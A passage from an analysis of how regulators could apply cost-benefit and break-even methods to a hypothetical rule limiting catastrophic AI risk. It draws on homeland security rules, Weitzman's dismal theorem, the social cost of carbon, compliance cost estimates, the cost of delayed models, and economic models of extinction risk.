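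The second case is a rule on the documents that travellers need to enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007), a study for Customs and Border Protection, took a different approach from TSA's. Document checks are not aimed at one particular kind of attack, and terrorists who find one target protected may choose another. The study therefore used an insurance model that covers dozens of kinds of attack on several thousand targets, each weighted by its probability. The model estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 7 to 13 percent.

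The threshold fell as the risk rose. The rule had to remove 14 to 26 percent of the risk if the true risk was half as large, and 3.5 to 6.6 percent if it was twice as large. By the same measure, the sample rule has to remove 78 percent of the risk at a 3 percent discount rate.

Neither analysis gave readers much reason to think the rule would meet its threshold. To accept the scanner rule, a reader had to believe that terrorists would otherwise destroy a large aircraft every couple of decades and that only the scanners would stop them. TSA could cite hidden objects its scanners had found, but not a rate of attacks. LaTourrette and Willis acknowledged that break-even analysis shows what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it will achieve. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, identified assumptions the department had left implicit and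 urged it to move towards explicit estimates of benefits. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) observed that none of OMB's methods by itself establishes a link between a rule and its expected benefits.

For another rule, the TSA did break-even calculations for four attack scenarios. In a Mercatus Center scorecard, reviewers gave the agency four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty but none for empirical evidence that the rule would work.

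Break-even analysis can also miss harm that a rule causes. In comments on the scanner proposal, Harper, Mueller and Stewart of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that some travellers would drive to avoid the scanners and that more would die on the roads. They also doubted that the machines worked. Opponents raised the road-death argument again in court, but in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. DHS* (2017) the D.C. Circuit found the agency's answer adequate and deferred to it on national security. An AI regulator might expect similar deference on a terrorist threat, but less on accidents.

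At a 2011 workshop for Customs and Border Protection, participants doubted that a full cost-benefit analysis of such rules was attainable or even desirable, according to proceedings RAND published in 2012. They recommended more descriptive break-even analysis, together with a "logic model" that traces each step from the rule to the outcome. They also suggested introducing rules in stages or through pilot programmes, so that the agency could compare places with and without them.

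The logic model would transfer well to AI. An agency could explain how a limit leads to better security at a developer, how that makes theft of a model less likely, and how many attacks depend on stolen models. Pilot programmes would help with the early steps, since an agency can measure attempted break-ins, but catastrophes are too rare for a pilot to show a change in their frequency.

### Whether the probabilities exist

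A break-even figure is useful only if someone can compare it with a probability, and some economists deny that anyone can do this for unprecedented events. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that on some questions, such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply the idea to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots", and think people can talk about them only through stories.

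Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risks with probabilities and uncertainties without them, because people act as if they had probabilities even when they say they don't. Someone who says the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway is unknowable, but still takes the subway to work, must think the chance is small. Phillips-Robins applies this to regulators, who can't decline to choose the way a person can decline a bet with a friend, because doing nothing about AI is also a choice that can turn out well or badly.

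A related argument is that people who refuse to think in consistent probabilities can lose money. Suppose an official would charge $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if an AI catastrophe happens within 20 years, and $90 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. A buyer who takes both spends $95 and is certain to collect $100, so the official loses $5. To avoid such losses, the official has to set prices that follow the rules of probability.

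These arguments prove less than Phillips-Robins needs. The tickets show that an official's probabilities should be consistent with one another, but 1 in 100 and 1 in a million can each belong to a consistent set. Friedman's argument shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. An official who rejects the sample rule at a 3 percent discount rate is acting as if it would cut the yearly chance by less than 7.8 in 10,000, which could mean any cut from zero up to that figure.

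The philosopher Jon Elster thought a political scientist could surely be pressed for a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would act on it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule go further and conclude that, under such uncertainty, preparing for the worst and hoping for the best are equally rational. Phillips-Robins replies that poor estimates are a reason to make better ones, since intuition suffers from the same biases and is harder to correct. That seems right where evidence can still change the estimate. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory changed forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics, but nothing anyone learns this decade will much improve an estimate about Norway in the year 3000.

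### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis can fail even when analysts have probabilities. His example was climate change. Scientists thought there was roughly a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by more than five degrees. Warming above about six degrees is very unlikely if the possible values follow a bell curve, but if they have a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent, and existing data cannot rule that out.

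The argument, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, combines this fat tail with a standard assumption about money. An extra dollar matters more to people when they are poor, and economists usually make its value proportional to

C^(−η),

where C is a person's consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. To decide how much to save for the future, an economist multiplies the value of a dollar in each possible future by that future's probability and adds up the results.

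Whether the sum has a limit depends on whether the probability of worse disasters falls faster than the value of a dollar rises. Suppose each disaster in a series leaves people with half the consumption of the one before, which makes a dollar worth four times as much. If each disaster is a tenth as likely as the previous one, it adds 0.4 times as much to the sum, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

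Weitzman finally showed that limited data can produce this second pattern. Researchers who have never seen an extreme outcome do not know how widely outcomes vary. When they allow for that uncertainty, the probability they assign to a disaster falls very slowly as its severity increases. Under Weitzman's assumptions, it eventually falls more slowly than by any fixed ratio, so the total is infinite for any positive η. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to leave a little more for the worst possible future.

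Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. The sum becomes finite once the analyst sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall, or puts a finite value on extinction. But the answer then depends heavily on where the floor is, and there is little evidence for any particular choice.

William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who valued money this way would spend nearly all their income to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, which nobody does. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would happen only if the climate were very sensitive, the damage were very severe, and governments did nothing for decades as the evidence accumulated.

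Robert Pindyck objected in 2011 that the debate should be about the whole range of likely losses rather than the fatness of the tail. If the value of an extra dollar has any upper limit, the amount worth paying to avoid a catastrophe is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify paying more than a fat-tailed one. Society also faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend almost all its income on preventing each one.

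Pindyck's reply holds for AI as well as for climate. Nordhaus's point about correcting course is less reassuring for AI, because an incident might give governments days to respond instead of decades. But the theorem doesn't affect the sample rule, which assumes that every incident kills exactly 100,000 people. Even if the death toll could vary, it couldn't exceed the country's population of 340 million, so the expected benefit would be finite, though it could still depend on a very small probability.

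### Tiny chances of vast losses

Suppose that one AI incident in 3,400 would kill every American and the rest would kill 100,000 people each. If the baseline chance of an incident is 1 in 1,000 a year, the yearly chance of the worst outcome is 1 in 3.4 million. Including that outcome still doubles the expected death toll, which could reverse an agency's conclusion, because the sample rule then passes easily at a 7 percent discount rate.

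Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of vast outcomes outweigh every other consideration. The standard legal example is Posner's particle accelerator. His expected loss of $60 million a year assumes a 1 in 10 million chance that its collisions would destroy the Earth. If the chance is 1 in 10 trillion, the expected loss is $60 a year. The decision depends entirely on which probability is right, and nobody can tell the two apart by intuition.

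There was at least some evidence about the accelerator's risk, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon's surface for billions of years without destroying it. AI has no such natural record, so an agency would be less able to rebut someone who asserts a frightening number without evidence.

Phillips-Robins explains that most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for saving noticeably more lives. If they keep accepting such trades, they end up with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number. Ignoring all chances below some cut-off would solve the problem, but it is awkward because people would have to refuse one trade that looks just like the ones they accepted. A developer could also get around a cut-off by dividing one risk into many parts that each fall below it.

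Phillips-Robins prefers to question the estimate itself, starting from a general view of what rules of this kind achieve and giving a surprising estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. If a claim to save ten times as many lives is twenty times less credible, its expected value is half as large, so making the claim bigger weakens it. This reasoning works for speculative programmes with no known mechanism, but it is less convincing for a danger that many specialists take seriously on separate grounds, because their agreement is evidence that the general view may be wrong.

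An agency can at least show how much of its result comes from the extreme cases. If the sample rule passed only because of a 1 in 3.4 million chance, readers should know that, but as defined it does not. Its baseline is about a 2 percent chance over 20 years, the kind of risk many people insure against.

### Paying more than the expected value

People buy insurance even though premiums exceed the average payout, because a large loss hurts more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. A government might likewise pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe.

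The formula from the dismal theorem gives one measure of how much risk aversion adds to the value of avoiding a loss. With η at 2, avoiding a loss that reduces everyone's consumption by a fraction d is worth 1 ÷ (1 − d) times the expected loss. That multiplier is 2 for a loss of half of all consumption and 10 for a loss of nine-tenths. A pandemic equivalent to a 17.5 percent drop would count for 21 percent more. But 100,000 deaths are equivalent to a drop of only about 0.15 percent, so the adjustment adds less than $2 million to the sample rule's yearly benefit of $1.17 billion. On this measure, risk aversion matters mainly for catastrophes that threaten a whole economy.

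There is little evidence for a separate premium on simultaneous deaths, but a premium of 21 percent would be enough for the sample rule to pass at 7 percent. When officials apply such a premium without stating it, they may keep measures that are not cost-effective, as seems to happen in security policy. A Cato Institute analysis found American decisions on counter-terrorism "exceptionally risk averse", with officials afraid to relax such measures.

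### Precaution and maximin

Under the precautionary principle, which is common in international environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle, combined with the human right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about its probability. Even if they are right, the duty would not settle whether an agency should allow a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

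Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without considering how likely that outcome is. Economists have mostly rejected maximin as a general rule because it implies unlimited aversion to risk. In an example from Phillips-Robins, maximin would keep a drug off the market because of a 0.001 percent chance of a hidden defect that would harm millions, even though the drug would almost certainly save thousands of lives.

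Sunstein has long criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle but defends maximin in limited circumstances, most fully in the 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*. Sunstein argues that maximin can be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not require an extreme sacrifice. A person who must choose between a modest certain loss and an unknown chance of ruin can reasonably accept the modest loss. Phillips-Robins answers that the first condition is never met, because every choice implies some probability.

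A more practical difficulty is that few policies remove the worst outcome. 100,000 people might die with or without the sample rule, but with it the country would also have spent $15 billion. Strict maximin therefore favours having no rule, which is presumably not what its supporters want.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a version in 1989 that avoids this result. The decision-maker compares the options under the least favourable of a set of credible probabilities. Suppose credible estimates of the baseline run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year. At 1 in 100, the expected loss without the rule is $13 billion a year. With the rule and full compliance, it is $130 million a year, plus the rule's cost of about $1.4 billion a year at a 7 percent discount rate. The rule is clearly the better option, but only because someone judged 1 in 100 to be credible, so people who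 disagreed about the probability can still disagree about which estimates to include.

Every version faces the objection that acting and not acting can both carry catastrophic risks. Sunstein made this point against the precautionary principle, and Phillips-Robins gives examples. Research on dangerous pathogens might start a pandemic or help to stop one, and missile defence might limit a nuclear war or provoke it. AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases. A regulator told to avoid the worst case can't do so when both choices have one. The body scanners posed the same problem on a small scale if fear of a bombing led the agency to adopt a measure that made more people drive.

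The two sides still need not be equal. A rule that delays one product by six months carries very different risks from a rule that bans a whole technology, and an agency can often judge which danger is larger without precise figures. But to do so it must compare likelihoods and losses, which is a rough cost-benefit analysis. Precaution is most useful as a tie-breaker, when the estimates are close and one of the possible mistakes would be irreversible.

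### Numbers with a qualitative case

Phillips-Robins proposed in 2022 that OMB amend Circular A-4 to cover small chances of extreme loss. At the time, no federal agency had published a cost-benefit assessment of preventing bioterrorism or of regulating hostile AI. The proposal uses "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, a much higher threshold than the ones in current bills or the sample rule.

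Under the amendment, agencies would still have to quantify costs and benefits as far as possible, including fat tails and uncertainty in the main inputs. They would also have to justify their analysis qualitatively in detail, especially where the result relied on a very low probability of a very large loss. Phillips-Robins wanted to prevent agencies from taking risky actions without considering catastrophe, and to prevent OIRA from demanding an impossible degree of certainty before it let agencies act to avert one. The amendment would therefore cover rules designed to reduce extreme risks and rules with other purposes that might affect those risks.

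Because the circular applies only to rules, Phillips-Robins also proposed principles for the rest of government. Agencies would keep a register of extreme risks in their field and would not dismiss a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require each relevant agency to send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates and proposals for action.

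For the sample rule, a good qualitative case would explain how an incident could happen, why developers would not prevent it without the rule, and which part of the rule would stop it. It would also name evidence that would change the agency's mind. This would largely answer the complaint about Homeland Security's break-even figures, and nothing in the 2003 circular prevents an agency from doing it now. A vivid story can persuade people for the wrong reasons, because added detail makes it more believable but less likely to be true in every particular. The qualitative case should therefore explain the numbers and never replace them.

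### Tail risk in the social cost of carbon

Federal agencies have already tried to include a fat-tailed risk in their analyses through the social cost of carbon, the estimated dollar damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. An interagency group set up under President Obama published the first government-wide figures in 2010. It ran three economic models of climate change many thousands of times, drawing the climate's sensitivity from a distribution with a long upper tail.

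The group reported average damage at three discount rates. At 3 percent, the average for a ton emitted in 2010 was about $21. It also reported a fourth figure of about $65, the 95th percentile at the same rate, to represent damage much worse than expected. Agencies could see that a rule might be worth three times as much if climate damage turned out to be that severe.

This only partly answered Weitzman. A percentile marks one point in the tail and gives no weight to anything beyond it, so damage in the worst 5 percent of runs could have doubled without changing the $65. The models also relied on assumptions about how much harm extreme warming would do, and Pindyck complained that those assumptions had almost no basis in theory or data. Phillips-Robins notes that some of the models left out extreme outcomes.

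The figures then changed with each administration. President Trump's first administration counted mainly domestic damage and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, which cut the value to between $1 and $7 a ton. The Biden administration restored the group's approach in 2021, with an average of $51 and a 95th percentile of $152 for emissions in 2020. A federal court in Louisiana blocked those figures, but an appeals court let agencies use them again in 2022, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*. In 2023 the EPA adopted a central value of $190.

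On his first day back in office, President Trump disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. On 5 May 2025, OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that they would need a dollar figure for greenhouse gases in "few to none" of their decisions. If a statute requires them to consider emissions, they should do the minimum. If courts require them to quantify emissions, they should not convert the tons into dollars, because OIRA considers the uncertainties "too great". Clark lists eight uncertainties, including economic growth, world population, future technology and the choice of discount rate. An agency facing an appeals court decision that requires a dollar value should ask the Justice Department whether it has to follow that decision in other cases.

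The guidance applies only to greenhouse gases, so it does not stop an agency from valuing a reduction in the chance of AI catastrophe. But nearly everything on Clark's list would be uncertain for AI too, and the reasoning conflicts with the 2003 circular that the same administration restored. Under that circular, an agency facing large uncertainty should use a probability distribution, or scenarios if a distribution is impossible. Clark is right that a single figure for climate damage can mislead, and the old practice of printing four figures was a reasonable response.

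Dropping the figures also removes a useful check. A rule that costs $500 million and avoids 10 million tons of emissions breaks even if avoiding a ton is worth $50. With the 2010 estimates, a reader could see that the rule failed at the average of $21 a ton but passed at the 95th percentile of $65, so the case for it depended on the chance of severe warming.

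## Counting costs, including AI benefits delayed or lost

A real agency would have to replace the sample rule's $15 billion with a total of separately estimated costs, including some that no company's accounts record. For example, if a rule delays the release of a useful model by a month, people lose the benefit of using it during that month.

| Cost | What the analyst counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
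| Testing | Evaluators' time and the chips that tests occupy | Developers would run some tests anyway |
| Audits | Auditors' time, and staff time spent answering them | Few prices are public |
| Security | Equipment, guards and slower work inside the company | The same measures also stop ordinary theft |
| Staff | Lawyers, compliance officers and safety researchers | Scarce specialists leave other useful work |
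| Government oversight | Salaries, computing and secure offices | Developers' own estimates omit it |
| Delayed release | What the new model would have added to existing ones | Some of the benefit may only arrive later |
| Weaker competition | Purchases that higher prices prevent | Most of a price rise is a transfer |
| Research not done | The value of discoveries that never happen | Nobody can observe them |

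Reviewers count only the costs that a rule adds to the baseline. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and each must already write and publish a company-wide safety framework. A federal rule that repeated this duty would add little to those companies' costs.

### Published estimates

Most published cost estimates cover paperwork. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal that companies report on their most powerful models and computing clusters. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each, and did not convert the hours into dollars. Even if lawyers did all the work, at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assume for them, the total would be about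 $500,000 a year. Industry groups objected that the department had greatly underestimated the work. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company estimated $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, or about $12 million at most for all 15.

Rinehart also had three chatbots play a compliance officer and estimate one company's first-year compliance hours. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. This is an easy way to check an official estimate, but neither relies on records of how long compliance actually took. In 2018 the government's audit office, GAO, found one official estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

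California's estimate for its new privacy rules shows the usual method, although those rules cover ordinary businesses. The state's economists allowed 120 hours for a risk assessment at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. If all 52,326 covered businesses had to comply, the first year would cost $354 million. Rinehart points out that outside consultants charge about $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760 per business. Rinehart's ten-year total for this provision, $4 billion to $7 billion on the state's numbers, is harder to accept, because the state expected $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million a year after that, which adds up to less than $1 billion.

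No comparable estimate exists for the cost of auditing frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and proposes that auditors examine security, internal use of models and safety decisions as well as released products, but it gives no price. Staffing costs offer a rough guide. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

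At a 3 percent discount rate, $15 billion at the start is equivalent to about $1 billion a year for 20 years. That would pay for some 2,200 people at AVERI's rate. Eight companies would each have to hire about 270 people to spend that much on staff. If a rule cost $15 billion, much of the money would therefore probably go to computing time and physical security, where public cost figures are scarcest.

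A rule can also impose costs on government agencies other than the regulator. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* cites a state estimate that a bill on automated decisions could cost California's own agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That bill covers far more systems than a frontier AI rule would, but a federal analysis should still count the costs to agencies whose use of AI the rule would affect.

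### Separating costs from transfers

A real cost uses up something valuable, while a transfer only moves money from one party to another. A fine paid by a developer is a transfer to the Treasury. An auditor's fee is mostly a real cost, even though it is income for the auditor, because the auditor could have done other useful work in that time.

A developer's lost sales are easy to mistake for a cost to the country. Suppose a rule delays one developer's model and $2 billion in sales goes to an American rival. If customers value the rival's model $100 million less and it costs the same to run, the country loses $100 million. The developer could truthfully report a much larger loss, but most of it would be the rival's gain. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 counts transfers out of the country as costs, so if the rival were foreign, the profit that moved abroad would count as a cost too.

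Weaker competition works similarly. Fixed compliance costs burden small developers most, and if some of them leave the market, the others can raise prices. Suppose prices start close to cost, then rise by 5 percent on $100 billion of sales, and customers buy 5 percent less. The remaining customers pay developers about $4.75 billion more, which is a transfer. Society loses only about $125 million in value from the purchases that no longer happen.

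Lost research is a cost, and potentially a large one. Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. The study shows that legal uncertainty can discourage research, but patent counts do not measure how valuable the lost research was. A clear limit might cause less uncertainty than open-ended liability, though a probability limit might cause more if nobody knows how to measure the probability.

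### What a month's delay costs

At a 3 percent discount rate, the sample rule has net benefits of $2.4 billion. If it also delays AI benefits worth $100 billion a year by one month, and that month's benefits are lost for good, the delay costs a twelfth of $100 billion, or $8.3 billion. The rule then has a net cost of about $5.9 billion. A nine-day delay would be enough to cancel the original net benefits.

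If a rule delays an AI model by a month, whether its benefits are lost or only postponed depends on how people would have used it. An office worker never gets back the hours the model would have saved that month, and a patient whom an earlier diagnosis would have saved dies. But a company that wants help redesigning a factory can do the work a month later and get nearly the same value. With a lasting discovery, the loss is partial, because people still get the discovery but spend a month without it.

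| What happens to the month's $8.3 billion | Cost of the delay | Sample rule's net benefits at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All lost | $8.3 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Half lost, half arrives a year later | $4.3 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| All arrives a year later | $0.24 billion | $2.2 billion |
| All arrives a month later | $0.02 billion | $2.4 billion |

The $100 billion should include only the benefits that the delayed models would add beyond what existing models already provide. Counting everything that AI contributes to the economy would greatly exaggerate the loss, because people can still use older models during the delay.

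A delay that applies to every release can cost more than a single postponement. If each new model comes out a month late, users are always a month behind. If the yearly benefits of AI would otherwise grow by $10 billion every year, that lag costs about $830 million a year, or $12.4 billion over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate. The rule might cause little delay if developers can do their safety work alongside the rest of development, so an agency should find out whether they can.

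Delaying models also postpones the risk they pose. If the delayed models carried the sample rule's whole baseline risk, keeping them off the market for a month would avoid about eight expected deaths, a benefit worth $108 million. This would offset only a small part of the $8.3 billion, but the offset would be much larger if the developer used the month to fix a serious fault.

### Deaths that a safety rule might cause

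Some of the delayed benefits could be lives saved. If new models would lead to medicines that prevent 21,600 American deaths a year, getting those medicines a month later would result in 1,800 deaths, as many as the sample rule is expected to prevent over 20 years. A month's delay to the models would delay the medicines by a full month if each stage of drug development waits for the one before. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, finding another a month sooner may help nobody. The agency also has to avoid counting these deaths twice if its $100 billion already includes the value of better health.

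A more disputed argument is that a rule's costs also lead to deaths, because people with less income may give up a home security system or a healthier way of living. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* estimates one extra death for about every $75 million of lost income. At that rate, the sample rule's $15 billion cost would lead to 200 deaths, compared with the 1,800 it is expected to prevent.

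Estimates of this figure vary widely. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi put it at $15 million, or roughly $30 million at today's prices. In 2021 James Broughel and Viscusi put it at about $109 million. The sample rule would cause 500 deaths at $30 million per death and about 140 at $109 million.

There is some evidence that losing income raises the risk of death. Poorer people die younger, and American workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs had higher death rates for years afterwards. But illness also makes people poor, and American death rates have often fallen in recessions. Much of the cost of an AI rule would also fall on shareholders, and a small loss of income would probably have little effect on their health.

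The institute adds that lost investment would have grown. In its example, a $1 billion rule saves 50 lives after five years, but after about ten years it has caused more deaths than it prevented, because $750 million of the money would otherwise have earned 7 percent a year. If that money is counted only once, though, the institute's figures imply that deaths would take more than 30 years to exceed the lives saved.

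In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the argument adds little whichever figure is right. A rule that costs more than $75 million per death avoided already fails at a VSL of $13 million. Adding 200 deaths to the sample rule's costs would be double counting, since the $15 billion already includes whatever people would have spent on their own safety. At $13 million each, those deaths would turn the rule's $2.4 billion gain into a loss of $0.2 billion. The comparison is more useful under a statute that bars the agency from weighing cost, because it compares deaths with other deaths, not with money.

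A third danger is that work moves to less careful developers, abroad or too small for the rule to cover. A model built elsewhere can still kill Americans. At a 3 percent discount rate, the sample rule cuts the yearly chance of an incident by only about 1.2 in 10,000 more than it needs to break even. If work that moved elsewhere raised the yearly chance by that much, the rule's net benefit would disappear.

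### McGinnis's case against regulating existential risk

The law professor John McGinnis (2010) makes a much broader argument from cost in *Accelerating AI*. He argues that AI gives countries a military advantage, so restricting research would empower "the worst nations on earth". He says the United States should instead support "friendly" AI, which could help prevent more dangerous versions and warn people about hazards from other technologies.

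McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, argued that there was "an overwhelming case" against regulating existential risk at present. He wrote that regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would block useful ones. He considered the benefits of AI certain and substantial and the danger neither imminent nor probable, so he thought regulators should wait until they know more. He also argued that national rules would help rogue states, and that an international ban would fail because no country can verify what researchers in another are doing. He again preferred subsidies for safe AI.

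Druzin and colleagues reply that international law on precaution requires measures to be cost-effective, a weaker condition than requiring benefits to exceed costs. They add that Sunstein, whom opponents of precaution often cite, makes an exception for catastrophes of unknown probability. On waiting, Lawfare makes the more practical point that regulators in other fields have long acted on risks they could not measure exactly.

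In a cost-benefit analysis, an outcome that is "not probable" still counts in proportion to its probability, and the agency has to weight the benefits of delayed research the same way. The difficulty of identifying dangerous research is a stronger objection to a list of banned experiments than to a limit on risk, which leaves the choice of methods to developers. But under a risk limit, developers would face the same difficulty.

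McGinnis's point about rival countries is harder to answer. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a technological lead is too brief to justify giving up safety, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. But with a gap that small, the United States could lose its lead after even a short delay. Verification looks less hopeless than McGinnis thought, because large AI projects need many specialized chips and researchers have proposed ways to monitor them. Distinguishing safety research from work that makes models more capable would still be difficult.

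Subsidies can supplement regulation. The agency could analyse spending some of the $15 billion on safety research as one alternative to the sample rule.

### How much extinction risk the benefits could justify

Two economic models treat the conflict between AI's benefits and dangers more formally. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that makes people richer but might end humanity. In the first version, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year brings a chance δ (delta) of extinction. Society should keep using the AI until

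v(c) = g ÷ δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters more.

Suppose growth is 10 percent a year and the yearly chance of extinction is 1 percent. Society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction along the way. If η is 2, consumption must grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly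 chance of extinction is 2 percent, g ÷ δ is only 5, already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

The same equation can be used to calculate when a delay is worthwhile. Giving up one month of 10 percent growth costs about 0.83 percent of consumption. With v at 6, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.14 percentage points.

In the second version, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

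| η | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because consumption can make people only so much better off, a limit the model doesn't place on longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and that gain can be compared directly with the lives at risk. A developer who thinks a rule costs too much therefore has a stronger argument if it points to medical progress rather than economic growth, provided the medical progress is credible.

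Giving later generations more weight sharpens this contrast. With infinite consumption and η at 3, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6 to 0.9 percent if death rates stay the same, but rises from 27 to 91 percent if they halve. Few people would accept a 9 in 10 chance of extinction for longer lives, which shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

Jones chose the extinction risks only to illustrate the trade-off, and warns that the model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is safer. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. An online extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds the option of a pause, and when its author ran corrected code in August 2025, some pause was best in certain cases. None of these thresholds applies directly to the sample rule, which addresses incidents that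 kill 0.03 percent of Americans.

### Slower adoption while people learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study whether to adopt a technology gradually while its harms are still uncertain. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

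If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > p × s × [O ÷ (ρ − a) + (d − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − b)].

O and N are the sector's output with the old and new technologies, a and b are those technologies' respective growth rates, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. The yearly chance of disaster is p, the chance that the sector cannot switch back is s, and d is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

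Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 percent chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance of disaster begins at 1 percent a year. Half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year, the new one grows at 2.6 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Under these assumptions, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years to adopt the new technology, and full adoption takes about 40. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

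In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes future benefits so large that losing a few early years matters less. Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or temporarily keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors.

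The long waits depend on two assumptions that may not fit AI. In the example, the two technologies start out equally productive, so people lose nothing at first by waiting, whereas a delayed AI model may already be much better than what they have. The second assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn by using it, they learn less while they wait. In Gans's model, which includes learning from use, faster adoption is generally better.

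In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the computing power for extra safety work should come from. Gan considers a developer that initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. At full speed, it would take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts. Taking computing power from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the developer no longer needs that computing power for research and can give it to customers.

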